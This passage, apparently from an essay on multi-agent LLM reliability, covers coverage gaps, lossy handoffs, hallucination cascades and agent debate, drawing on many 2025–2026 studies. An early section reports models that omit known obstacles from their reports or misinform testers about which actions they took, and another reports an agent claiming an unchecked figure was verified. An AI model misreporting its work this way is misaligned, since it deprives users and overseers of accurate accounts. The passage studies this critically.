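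If all ten workers report nothing, the odds that the clause exists are p/(1−p) × m/(1−f). With the same p and m and a fabrication rate of 2%, the probability is about 9%. The number of workers does not appear in the formula. Because each worker read a different part, their ten reports amount to one complete reading of the lease, and the result is only as reliable as the one worker whose part would have contained the clause.

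### Failed readings that go unreported

The 9% figure holds only if every worker read its part. Sometimes a file doesn't open or a tool returns an error, and the worker reports its findings without mentioning the failure. If each part has a one-in-ten chance of going unread, the effective miss rate rises from 10% to 19%, and the probability that the clause exists after ten noes is about 16%. The lead can't make this correction, because a "no" from a worker that never opened the file can look identical to a "no" from one that read it carefully.

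Recent models still leave obstacles out of their reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, has a section headed "Blocker Deception". The card's overview, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes both models as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", although they performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests.

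Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report of a related fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. The model reportedly misinformed testers about which actions it had and hadn't taken.

OpenAI was testing agents on work in general, so these results don't give a rate for document workers. They are still a reason to be cautious about a worker's own account of what it read. A line such as "I checked the whole lease" is generated text like the rest of the reply and can be wrong in the same ways.

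### What should a worker report about its coverage?

A useful report from worker B might read: "I have the lease from clause 7.4 to the end, except Schedule 2, which did not load. Clauses 7.1 to 7.3 are not in my text. I read all the text I have, looked for terms on ending, breaking, surrendering or cancelling the lease, and found none."

This is a few words longer than "section 7 has no term about ending the lease early", and each addition addresses one of the faults above. The clause numbers show which part of the lease the "no" covers. "I read all of it" distinguishes a full reading from a search, and a worker that only searched should give its search terms and the number of passages it opened. The list of synonyms lets the lead check whether the worker tried the word the lease uses. The last sentence lets the lead act on a failure it would otherwise miss.

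The worker shouldn't have to supply all of this itself. Software can record which pages it delivered, whether it truncated them and which files failed to open, then attach that record to the worker's reply. This is safer than relying on the model's description, where most of the errors in Min and colleagues' test began. The worker still has to report what it looked for and whether it found it, because putting a page in a model's context doesn't prove that the model used it.

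If each worker's reply lists the clauses it read, a short program can check whether the workers covered every clause the tenant asked about. If any clause of section 7 is missing from the combined list, the lead has no basis for answering "no" about section 7, however many workers found nothing. In the lease example, worker A would report a right to leave early in clause 7.3, and worker B would report finding no such right in clause 7.4 onwards. Those replies don't conflict, so the lead would have had no reason to invent the landlord's consent to reconcile them.

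## What is lost when workers report to the lead?

A list of the clauses that each worker read shows the lead whether the team covered the lease, but not what the workers left out of their replies. They have to leave out most of what they read, since a report as long as the lease would defeat the purpose of dividing the lease among them. But a detail's importance can depend on text that only another worker has.

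Suppose the tenant asks for the earliest date she can leave. One worker has the first page, which gives the start of the lease as 1 March. Another has clause 7.3, which lets her leave after the first year. A third has Schedule 3, two pages about building work in the flat, including a line that gives the start of the lease as 1 June, when the work ends. This worker replies that Schedule 3 covers building work and gives no right to leave early.

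The summary is accurate, and the worker has no obvious reason to mention the date, because its context doesn't show that the right to leave depends on the start date or that the first page gives a different one. The lead adds a year to 1 March and gives the tenant a date that may be three months too early. A coverage list wouldn't help, since the worker read all of Schedule 3, and a second worker with the same two pages would probably leave out the same line.

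### How much of the answer can a report carry?

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, express the loss as an inequality. Let C be the full text, M the messages that agents write from it, and Y the correct answer. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Messages written from a text can't hold more information about the answer than the text did, and they may hold less. But this is a limit on an ideal reader. It assumes that a single agent has the whole text and makes full use of it, and real models often don't.

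A good summary can make answers more accurate. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of models in which a small model, given the question, summarised a document and a larger one answered from the summary alone. On questions about patient records, pairs whose summariser had 7 to 8 billion parameters were about four percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o reading the records itself. On financial reports, they reached 97% of GPT-4o's accuracy.

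The choice of summariser mattered more than the choice of answering model. On the patient records, replacing the smallest Qwen-2.5 summariser with the 7-billion-parameter one raised accuracy by 60%, while enlarging the answering model from 70 to 405 billion parameters raised it by at most 12%. This makes sense because a stronger answering model can't recover a detail that the summary omits.

He and colleagues also sorted the summarisers' errors. In 36.3% of them the summary contained a wrong answer, in 33.3% it contained no answer, and in 30.4% it left out details that the answer needed. One question was where a cancer patient had metastases, or secondary tumours. Her records named seven sites: brain, lungs, liver, heart, lymph nodes, muscles and bone. The summary mentioned a tumour in the brain and another in the lymph nodes, then reduced the rest to "multiple metastases" on a scan. The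 phrase was accurate, but from it the answering model could add only "multiple unspecified locations" to its list.

These models were small and are now old, and newer ones may well summarise better. But recent work on agents that write software also found omissions. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compared answers based on an agent's report with answers to the same questions based on the full record of its work. For every agent tested, information missing from the report contributed most to the gap in accuracy.

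### Seventy-three planted conflicts

The summariser in the metastasis case had the whole record and the question, but a worker in a divided team has less information. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* measured the effect of this by planting 73 pairs of conflicting numbers in the documents for 11 legal review tasks. The tasks come from the Legal Agent Benchmark, which the legal AI company Harvey released in May 2026. The full benchmark has more than 1,200 tasks in 24 areas of practice, according to LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026).

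The researchers ran GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and Claude Haiku twice on each task under three policies, with comparable spending for each model:

- With *no delegation*, a single agent did all the reading.
- With *required delegation*, the lead had to use workers, each worker got a separate set of documents, and the lead had only restricted access to the sources.
- With *optional delegation*, the lead could use workers but could also inspect the documents, and workers' reading could overlap.

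Each policy had 438 chances to catch a conflict (73 conflicts × three models × two runs). A model judge decided whether each final report had flagged the conflict.

| Policy | Agents read both figures | Final report flagged the conflict | Flagged for every 100 pairs read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No delegation | 50.2% | 16.2% | 32 |
| Required delegation | 68.7% | 13.2% | 19 |
| Optional delegation | 62.8% | 24.2% | 39 |

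Requiring delegation got more of the evidence read, and yet the team caught fewer conflicts than a single agent did.

To find out where the conflicts disappeared, the researchers looked for both conflicting figures in the text that agents opened, the workers' reports, the evidence available to the lead, and the final report. In their example of the company with two revenue figures, the workers read both but report only one. They leave out the other because it looks unremarkable in a document that contains no conflicting figure. The lead then presents the reported figure as settled fact. No agent has misstated anything, and checking the figure against its source document would show a match.

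Under required delegation, most of the pairs that workers read were lost when the workers reported to the lead. Workers read both figures for 301 of the 438 pairs, but their reports contained both for only 106 of those 301 (35.2%). The lead never recovered the missing figures from anywhere else. It flagged 58 conflicts, so some pairs were also lost after both figures had reached it.

The comparison between policies is less secure than the loss between reading and reporting, which is much larger and doesn't depend on comparing policies. Requiring delegation raised the share of pairs read by 44.5 percentage points for Haiku, but by only 8.9 for GPT-5.6 and 2.1 for GPT-6. Detection fell by 5.5 points for each GPT model and rose by 2.1 for Haiku. So most of the extra reading came from Haiku, while the drop in detection came entirely from the GPT models. The overall drop was 13 conflicts out of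 438, which could be luck. Optional delegation had the highest detection rate for all three models, which makes its advantage harder to dismiss.

### Both figures with one worker, or one figure each

If workers drop figures because they can't see the conflict, a team should do better when one worker reads both figures. To test this, the researchers split the 301 pairs by whether one worker had read both, and checked how the single agent had done on the same conflicts.

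| Who read the two figures | Pairs | Team flagged | Single agent flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One worker read both | 111 | 34.2% | 22.5% |
| The figures were split between workers | 190 | 10.0% | 18.9% |

The single agent did only slightly worse on the split pairs, so those conflicts were probably not much harder in themselves. The team caught about half as many of them as the single agent did, even though the comparison favoured the team by including only pairs the team had read, whether or not the single agent had read them.

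Part of the difference arose in the workers' reports. The reports omitted at least one of the two figures in 50.5% of cases when one worker had read both, and in 73.2% when the figures were split between two workers. If each of two workers had a 52% chance of including its figure, independently of the other, they would report both figures 27% of the time, close to the observed 26.8%. A worker that had read both figures reported both 49.5% of the time, about as often as a single figure would be reported on its own. A single worker seems to keep or drop the two figures together, while separate workers choose independently and must both include their figures for the lead to receive the pair. The researchers didn't test this explanation, though.

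The lead's own performance differed even more. When both figures reached it from one contributor, it flagged 72.2% of the conflicts. When they came from separate workers, it flagged 17.1%. These percentages imply that 52 of the 58 conflicts it caught came from a single contributor. (This grouping differs a little from the one in the table, since some workers picked up the second figure from a shared draft.)

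The 72.2% may measure how well workers detect conflicts as much as how well leads do. A worker that puts two conflicting figures in its report has presumably often noticed the conflict and described it, in which case the lead only needs to repeat the finding. When the two figures are in separate reports, the lead has to notice for itself that they describe the same thing.

### Is delegation itself to blame?

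Required delegation forced the lead to use workers, kept the workers' documents separate and restricted the lead's access to the sources. Any of these changes could have hurt detection. The success of optional delegation suggests that using workers wasn't the main problem, but that policy also let the lead choose when to delegate, so it doesn't isolate a cause either. The researchers propose a cleaner experiment that would keep the evidence the same and vary only which agent receives each piece.

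There are other reasons for caution. The 438 observations come from only 11 tasks, so they are not independent. All the conflicts were numerical, and a contradiction between two descriptions of a repair duty might be easier or harder to catch. The researchers chose the cut-off points for GPT-5.6's required-delegation runs after the fact. When they checked results by hand, they also found three cases in which the judge had credited a neighbouring comparison instead of the planted conflict, which is not negligible beside a difference of 13. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

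Another experiment shows that several agents can find far more contradictions than one. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted 20 contradictions in the documentation of each of 16 software projects. In the harder version of the test, agents had to find them among 320 passages. A single agent built on Claude 5 Sonnet found 10.6% of the contradictions, and eight agents found 57.5%.

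This system had no lead. Agents posted short notes to a shared store that any of them could search, and they could still read the documentation themselves. In one logged run, where the conflicting passages gave 400 MB and 720 MB, a note from step 2 completed the match at step 219. The agent that wrote the note didn't have to know what it would conflict with, because another agent could find it later. The worker with Schedule 3 had only one chance to mention 1 June, in its report to the lead.

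Eight agents also do more work than one, so sharing doesn't explain the whole rise. Qi and colleagues also compared teams that all had four agents, using a much smaller model and an easier version of the test. The agents found 10.0% of the contradictions with shared notes, 6.6% when each could search only its own notes, and 8.1% with no notes at all. The scoring was generous because it didn't penalize false reports, though a list of mostly false contradictions would be less useful to a reader.

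### Conditions and caveats

The details that workers drop include numbers that look unremarkable and conditions attached to facts, like the notice period that worker A left out.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, measured a similar loss in 36 invented workplace scenarios. Each had a conversation containing facts the next agent needed, some sensitive information, and rules about its use, such as "for the coordinator only". A model summarised the conversation for the next agent, and a model judge scored how well the summary kept each rule and fact, from 1 (preserved) to 0 (absent).

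| Summarising model | Rules, ordinary handoff | Rules, 25-word limit | Facts, 25-word limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.95 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

When workers' reports were limited to 25 words, between 25% and 39% of the rules were lost completely, but none of the facts were. That limit is very tight. At 40 words, GPT-5-mini still scored 0.92 on the rules, although Qwen3-32B had already dropped to 0.71. Wang and colleagues tested whether models cut rules first because they treat them as background, but relabelling the rules as instructions made no consistent difference.

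Losing a rule changed what the next agent did. GPT-5-mini disclosed sensitive information in 44 of 48 cases when it received no rule, in 35 when it received the vague advice to "use discretion", and in 2 when it was told explicitly that the information was confidential. So a worker that shortens "the tenant must give sixty days' written notice" to "notice terms apply" may preserve almost nothing useful.

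Disclosure also happened without a handoff. In a control test, a single GPT-5-mini agent with the full rules disclosed the information in 20 of 48 cases, so an agent can fail to apply a rule that is in its context. These scenarios concern privacy, though, and agents may not handle conditions in a contract the same way.

A report can also keep a condition but no longer present it as binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer who finds that a file lacks the security approval required before it is sent out. The handoff mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality, and the next agent asks to send the file. Searching the handoff for the word "approval" would not reveal the problem, because the word is still there.

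Sun and colleagues took 64 handoffs in which a condition had been weakened and ran each through two versions of the receiving agent. The agent recognised the condition as binding in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. When the researchers restored the full condition, including who could grant approval and what to do in the meantime, recognition rose to 99.2% and forbidden actions fell to zero. The receiving agents could therefore follow the condition when the handoff stated it in full. The researchers had designed the handoffs to put pressure on the conditions, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary handoffs fail.

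In another of their tests, light summarising weakened the condition in 25% of handoffs but led to no forbidden actions, so someone who checked only the outcome would have missed every case.

In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conclusions drawn from real documents, rather than rules. They collected 300 management discussions from the quarterly filings of large American companies. GPT-5.4-mini reduced each to 20 bullet points, about 4% of its original length. Two other models then judged whether the text suggested that the share price would fall by more than 5% over the next quarter, rise by more than 5%, or do neither.

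The verdict from the summary differed from the verdict on the filing in 31.5% of cases. Some of that is noise, since the models changed their verdicts on 7.0% of filings when they read the same filing again. For 297 transcripts of calls with investors, the rates were 24.9% and 5.7%. Each verdict is a model's reading of one document, not a full investment recommendation, and human analysts might be less easily swayed.

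Lee and colleagues then broke the filings into individual facts and labelled each as a headline result, context for a headline, or boilerplate. Context, which included caveats and comparisons with earlier periods, made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% in the summaries. When they added the missing context back to summaries that had changed the verdict, the original verdict returned in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of boilerplate or random facts restored it in only 16% to 19%. Lost context therefore explains some of the changed verdicts, but most stayed changed even after the context was added back.

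It also helped to tell the model from the start to keep the comparisons and caveats that gave each point its meaning. With the output still in 20 bullets, the rate of changed verdicts fell from 31.5% to 21.2% on filings, but only from 24.9% to 22.1% on investor calls.

Even with that prompt, models differed in what they kept. On a call with investors, managers at the defence company Lockheed Martin said they couldn't yet put a figure on the opportunity from Golden Dome, an American missile-defence project, and warned that older programmes might still cause losses. GPT-5.4-mini's summary called munitions and Golden Dome "the main new upside" and left out the warning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept both qualifications. A model that judged the full transcript neutral also judged DeepSeek's summary neutral, but it predicted that the shares would rise when given GPT-5.4-mini's summary.

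## What happens to an invented detail as it passes down a chain of agents?

An invented figure is easier to notice than a lost caveat, because a reader can compare the figure with the source, while nothing in the text shows that a caveat is missing. But the figure becomes harder to check as agents down the chain calculate with it, describe it and draw conclusions from it. After a few steps, the text may no longer contain anything a reader could look up directly.

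Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, give an example involving Boeing's cost of goods sold, the direct cost of making what the company sells. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the first agent reports $71.2 billion. The second compares that figure with the previous year's and calculates a rise of 8.3%. The third writes that Boeing "faced significant cost headwinds" and blames supply chain disruptions. The fourth, which doesn't have the company's filings, approves the report as well structured and soundly reasoned.

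A checker can verify the $71.2 billion with one look at the filing. The 8.3% isn't in the filing, so checking it means finding two figures and redoing the calculation. The filing may well mention supply chain disruptions, since a company can have them whether its costs rise or fall, and the mention would then seem to support the claim. In this example, the third agent explains an increase that didn't happen. A rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies about $65.7 billion the year before, and the true figure would be a fall of about 4% from that.

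The second agent's arithmetic is correct for the number it received. According to *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (2026), the defining feature of this failure is that each later output is correct given its corrupted input, so checking any single step finds no error.

Recent models can make the same kind of mistake. In a case from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a user pasted in a claim that an approved dollar-to-euro rate had moved from 0.92 to 0.88. According to the company's records, only an external treasury feed could show such a change. GPT-5.6 Sol told a second agent to put 0.88 in the rate file, and the second agent did so and confirmed the edit. The first agent then checked the file and told the user that it reflected the live treasury rate, although neither agent had checked whether 0.88 was the correct rate.

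### Planting 346 errors

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* had already found that a single model's early mistake can lead it to further mistakes that it wouldn't otherwise make. Singh and Pawar wanted to measure what happens when different agents carry out the later steps.

The chain had four agents, all built on GPT-4o-mini. A Researcher, the only agent with access to the company filings, extracted figures from them. An Analyst calculated changes and ratios from the Researcher's output, and a Writer turned the analysis into a report of 300 to 500 words. A Reviewer then checked whether the report was consistent with itself.

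The questions came from FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings with answers written by experts. For each of 140 questions, a program altered two or three numbers in the Researcher's output before the Analyst received it, planting 346 errors in total. It raised or lowered dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

Singh and Pawar then checked each agent's output for the errors in two ways. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, flagged suspicious claims without seeing any source. A program compared the numbers with the reference answers, the supporting evidence and the Researcher's unaltered output.

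| Output examined | GPT-4o judge | Number-matching program | Either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest fall came when the Analyst turned raw figures into calculations, and the next largest when the Writer turned those into prose. The Reviewer made little difference. In the final reports, both methods missed the same 82 of the 346 errors.

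Singh and Pawar interpret the fall as errors becoming harder to recognise, but it may also reflect errors disappearing from the text. The percentages count all 346 errors at every stage, and a judge can't flag a number that the Writer has left out. In a later experiment with a chain that used Gemini 2.5 Flash and had no checks, about 39% of the planted numbers were missing from the final reports. Most disappeared at the Writer's step, probably in part because a short report has no room for every figure.

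If the GPT-4o-mini chain lost numbers at a similar rate, the judge flagged about 84% of those still present at the end, compared with about 74% at the start, so detection didn't get worse. The true change is probably somewhere between no decline and the full drop from 72.0% to 50.9%, because a search for the planted number misses errors that survive only in a derived form, such as the 8.3%. The mechanism in the Boeing example is plausible, but the drop isn't a reliable measure of it because it may also reflect numbers that disappeared along the chain.

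The experiment does show how little a judge can do without the source. Singh and Pawar gave the Researcher's altered output, where the errors should be easiest to find, to four more models. Llama 3 70B detected 51.4% of the errors, and Qwen3.5-397B, the best of them, detected 87.0%. All four detected more of the errors in percentages (71% to 98%) than in dollar amounts (49% to 86%). A profit margin that is ten points too high can look absurd, but $71.2 billion is a believable cost for Boeing. That figure is off by 12.8%, less than any of the planted changes to dollar amounts, so it would probably be harder to detect than the errors in the test. Singh and Pawar didn't test shifts below 5%.

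### A check at every handoff

Singh and Pawar also used the Gemini chain to test a remedy, a *handoff check*, which compares one agent's output with the source before the next agent receives it. Their check was a program that compared numbers with reference values and allowed a 2% difference. When it found a wrong number, it added a note with the correction and an instruction for the next agent to use it. They ran the chain with no checks, with one check after the last agent, and with a check at each of the three handoffs.

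| | No checks | One check at the end | A check at every handoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no planted error left | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Consistency score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Handoff checks removed most of the errors. The end check could only detect errors, because no agent came after it to correct them. It couldn't have changed the reports, so the 2.3-point difference between the first two columns must be chance variation between runs. Comparing checks that led to corrections with one that didn't is weak evidence for Singh and Pawar's conclusion that the timing of a check matters more than the method. In the GPT-4o-mini chain, a similar program flagged 67.1% of the errors in the final output, so an end check that could send a report back for repair might have removed many errors too.

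The consistency scores are also noisy. The end check couldn't affect the writing, yet its reports scored 0.28 higher than those with no checks. Reports with handoff checks scored 0.23 lower than those with no checks, a difference small enough to be noise. Handoff checks may still have lowered quality somewhat. In 87 of the 266 cases where one caught an error, the wrong figure disappeared but the right one didn't replace it, which left a gap in the analysis. The scoring also didn't take the filings into account, so a coherent report built on the incorrect $71.2 billion figure could score higher than an accurate one with a gap.

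The checks were given the right answers, which a real team wouldn't have. If a team is reading a lease, its checker has no list of correct fees, so it has to find the relevant clause and interpret it, and it can make mistakes at both steps. The 16.2% is therefore closer to what a chain can achieve with a nearly perfect checker than to what an ordinary system would achieve. Because the researchers planted every error, the experiment also can't measure how often such chains produce errors of their own.

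### Why the misses don't multiply

Singh and Pawar also offer a formula for predicting how many errors get through. If sₖ is the share of errors that check k fails to catch, then

P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%

The measured figure was 16.2%, and they attribute the gap to numbers that changed format, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B".

The formula has a more basic problem. Multiplying is correct only if s₂ is the miss rate among errors that got past the first check, and s₃ the rate among errors that got past the first two, but the published rates are shares of all 346 errors. The first check caught 261 of them (75.4%), and the three checks together caught 266 (76.9%). The later two checks therefore found only five of the 85 errors that the first one missed. If the multiplication were valid, they would have found about 48.

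All three checks missed the same 80 errors, which is 23.1% of the total and more than twice the predicted 10.6%. Fewer errors survived (16.2%), presumably because some of the missed ones dropped out by themselves, as they did in the unchecked chain. The prediction was fairly close to the measured survival rate partly by luck.

The three checks were the same program with the same reference values and tolerance, so they shared blind spots, as workers that are copies of one model do. If the first check mishandled a number format, the others could mishandle it too.

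The 10.7% catch rate for the third check is also misleading, because it is a share of all the planted numbers, and only 24.6% of them were still in the text by then. Singh and Pawar take the figure as evidence that errors are almost impossible to recover from prose. Going by the published counts, though, the first check caught about 78% of the errors present, the second 74% and the third 44%. Prose does seem harder to check than raw figures, but not nearly as hard as an "escape rate" of 89.3% suggests.

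The later checks may also have helped by repeating earlier corrections, since a single note may not be enough to make an agent drop a number. After the first check had flagged 261 errors, 243 planted numbers were still in the Analyst's output, so the Analyst often repeated a wrong figure despite the note correcting it. The second check mostly flagged the same errors again, and only 85 planted numbers remained after the Writer's step. Singh and Pawar never ran the chain with only the first check, so their results don't show whether the other two are worth having.

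### Can later agents remove errors?

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found that answers improved in one respect as they moved down a chain. The researchers ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B, on ten topics that included photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent after the first received the original prompt and everything the earlier agents had written, but no source document.

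Software split each of the 1,250 responses into claims and scored them from 0 (supported) to 1 (unsupported), partly by similarity to a list of reference facts and partly with a model judge. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. Both changed less in the two-agent chains, where the score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 and accuracy from 0.795 to 0.790.

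Jamshidi and colleagues also matched claims from one agent to the next. They classified 35.2% as corrected, 19.4% as weakened, 21.3% as errors that carried on unchanged, and 7.3% as errors that got worse. Another 11.4% of claims disappeared, and in 3.8% of cases an agent spoiled or needlessly removed a correct claim. Part of the improvement therefore comes from deletion, since an agent can lower its share of unsupported claims by writing less. Some of the claims it cuts will be true.

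A single model that retrieved documents before answering made more unsupported claims than the three-agent chain but was more accurate, scoring 0.815 in one comparison and 0.798 in another. Someone who needs the right fee from a lease may be better off using a single model with the document.

It is also unclear why the score fell. GPT-5.3's average over the whole experiment, 0.418, exactly matches the average for first agents, and Llama's exactly matches the score at the end of the three-agent chains. That implies that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main runs and Llama always went third. The score could therefore have fallen because Llama's answers score lower whatever its position in the chain.

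A separate comparison of six model orders suggests that a model's position in the chain also matters. GPT-5.3 scored 0.418 when it wrote first, but chains that ended with it had final scores of 0.326 and 0.338. If those runs are comparable with the main ones, position accounts for a little over half of the fall and the choice of models for the rest. Jamshidi and colleagues also describe chains of five and seven agents and a test with planted errors, but report no results for either.

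### Do the two results conflict?

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. In both experiments the later agents had no source to consult, but in *Hallucination Cascade* they often did not need one. Photosynthesis comes up thousands of times in a model's training data, so the model can recognise a false claim about it and correct it. The model is much less likely to have learned a particular company's costs in a particular year. An agent that receives only the figure $71.2 billion has no grounds for changing it to $63.1 billion.

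The studies also examined different errors. Jamshidi and colleagues scored the models' own mistakes, which may include many vague or overstated claims that a careful editor would tone down, while Singh and Pawar planted precise wrong numbers that fitted the surrounding text. The scores also measure different things. The average across all claims can fall even if one important false number survives to the end, especially since changing a digit may barely affect a similarity score.

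Questions about a private document are closer to the Boeing case. A lease's terms aren't in any model's training data, so an agent that corrects them from general knowledge can make the answer less faithful to the lease. For example, if the lease sets a fee of five months' rent and most leases set two, the agent might change five to two because two is more typical.

Cao and Dou (2026) found in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that unsupported material grew along a chain of agents. They passed each of a set of claims that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts through five agents. Each agent received only the previous agent's text and had to write a "concise verified summary" of it, with nothing to verify the text against. The models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

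When the same model served as all five agents, the unsupported share of the text rose from 20.7% after the first agent to 31.1% after the fifth, with each agent adding less than the one before. With five different models, the share rose from 6.0% to 59.0%. More than half of that increase came at the fourth agent, Mistral 7B. Cao and Dou tested only one order of models, so the jump could be due to Mistral, its position or the input it received.

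Their measure counts anything that neither the original claim nor the evidence supports, even if it is true. If an agent adds a film's correct release year from memory, the unsupported share goes up. In *Hallucination Cascade*, the same addition could have matched a reference fact and lowered the score. So a chain's output can become more factually accurate but less faithful to the text it started with.

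Cao and Dou then repeated the test with a record attached to each claim, giving its source, evidence and history and stating that nothing supported it. In the one-model chains, unsupported additions never exceeded 2.1% of the text, and about 97% of the final claims still meant the same as the originals. The records may not be the only reason for the improvement. Agents also had to return the claim in a fixed format with separate fields, which may have encouraged copying. The claims were no better supported at the end than at the start. Keeping "the landlord must agree" intact and marked "unsupported" is useful only if the agent that writes the answer reads the mark and leaves the claim out. Methods that trace a claim to its source can also use these records.

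### Documents that agents edit again and again

The errors in *The Hallucination Snowball* were planted, but models also damage text on their own. To measure this, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) built a test called DELEGATE-52, described in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. It covers 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

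Each test pairs an edit with its reverse. In one test, a model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order in a new session. A perfect model would recover the original, so a program can measure the damage by comparing the result with the original instead of a reference answer. Laban and colleagues chained ten round trips, for a total of twenty edits.

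After two edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro's documents scored 96.8% for similarity to the original, Claude 4.6 Opus's 94.2% and GPT 5.4's 94.3%. After twenty, they scored 80.9%, 73.1% and 71.5% respectively. The average loss across all 19 models was about half. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may well do better, since OpenAI's models improved from 14.7% with GPT-4o to 71.5% with GPT 5.4 in sixteen months.

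Models got through some round trips almost perfectly and then lost ten points or more in a single one. These large drops accounted for at least 80% of each model's total loss, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one in 38% of runs. A chain that has worked well for several steps can therefore still fail badly at the next one.

Stronger models also did less visible damage. For GPT-4o and GPT 5 Nano, 70% to 73% of the loss was missing content, which a reader might notice because the document shrinks. For the two Claude models, missing content was only 22% to 27% of the loss, and the rest was content that was present but wrong. When documents stayed close to their original length, model judges tended to rate them as close to the original even if they had serious errors, and GPT 5.4's ratings of the damage had a correlation of only 0.47 with the program's.

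GPT 5.4 kept 87.1% of the content when it repeated one edit and its reverse ten times, but 66.9% when the edits changed from round to round. Agents in a chain usually have different jobs, so they may be closer to the second case, though Laban and colleagues tested only one model at a time. GPT 5.4 also lost more from longer documents, keeping 91.4% of those with about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% of those with about 10,000. Giving four models tools for handling files and running code lowered their final scores by an average of six points, although the setup was basic.

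These rates don't carry over to question answering. An editor has to preserve the whole document, so any altered line counts as an error, while an answer depends on only a few lines and may be unaffected. Editing also replaces the text, so each agent starts from the previous agent's version. A team answering questions about a lease normally doesn't change it, so any agent with access to the lease can reread clause 7.3. If the agents pass on only summaries, later agents can't check the original and are in much the same position as the editors in DELEGATE-52.

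Microsoft published *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* after the paper drew attention. The notes describe the benchmark as a stress test that doesn't measure whether users get what they need. They also point out that working systems can reduce the damage with verification and specialised tools, and that Python code lost less than 1% on average.

Notes that agents keep for themselves are a closer parallel to summaries in a chain. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents built on four different models could freely revise their stored notes as they worked through a long series of tasks. At first, the agents were more accurate with notes than without them. As they kept rewriting the notes, accuracy peaked and then declined with all four models, though stronger models peaked at a different point.

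## Do agents correct one another when they discuss the answer?

Agents that talk to each other can ask where a figure came from, whereas an agent in a chain can't because it has only the previous agent's text. Suppose worker B, which has the lease from clause 7.4 onwards, says that section 7 has no term about leaving early. Worker A can reply by quoting clause 7.3, and B can withdraw the claim before it reaches the tenant.

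Discussion should also help expose invented details. Agents that have read the clause will report the same fee, while agents that guess will often give different ones, so disagreement is a sign that the answer needs checking. This depends on the agents making different mistakes, but copies of one model often make the same mistake, as the 22 *LongAgent* workers did when they named the wrong newspaper.

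### Debate against a simple vote

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had several copies of ChatGPT answer a question separately. Each copy then received the others' answers and wrote a new one, for one or more rounds. In one run, two copies counted the gems in a treasure chest. One got 225 and the other got the correct answer, 595. After reading the other's working, the first copy changed its answer to 560 and then to 595.

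Du and colleagues had three copies of a model debate their answers over two rounds. The copies got 81.8% of arithmetic problems right, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote and 67.0% for one copy alone. Debate also made short biographies of computer scientists more accurate, at 73.8% against 66.0% for one copy. The researchers suggest that copies disagree about facts the model is unsure of and then leave those facts out. But they also found the copies "agreeable", and prompts that made each copy hold on to its own answer led to longer debates and better results.

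Later results were less favourable. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested groups of five agents on seven question sets, again without a source document. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | One agent | Best form of debate | Majority vote without debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Debate beat a single agent, but counting the opening answers did better still, and most forms of debate got worse as they went on.

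Choi and colleagues explain this with a model of how an agent changes its mind. The agent puts some weight on each possible answer. Let s be the total weight and p the share of it on the correct answer. The agent then sees n answers from its peers, and adds one unit of weight to an answer each time a peer gives it. If the peers are as reliable as the agent, np of their answers are correct on average, so the expected new share is

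(ps + np)/(s + n) = p

A round of discussion can move an agent towards the truth or away from it, but on average it does neither.

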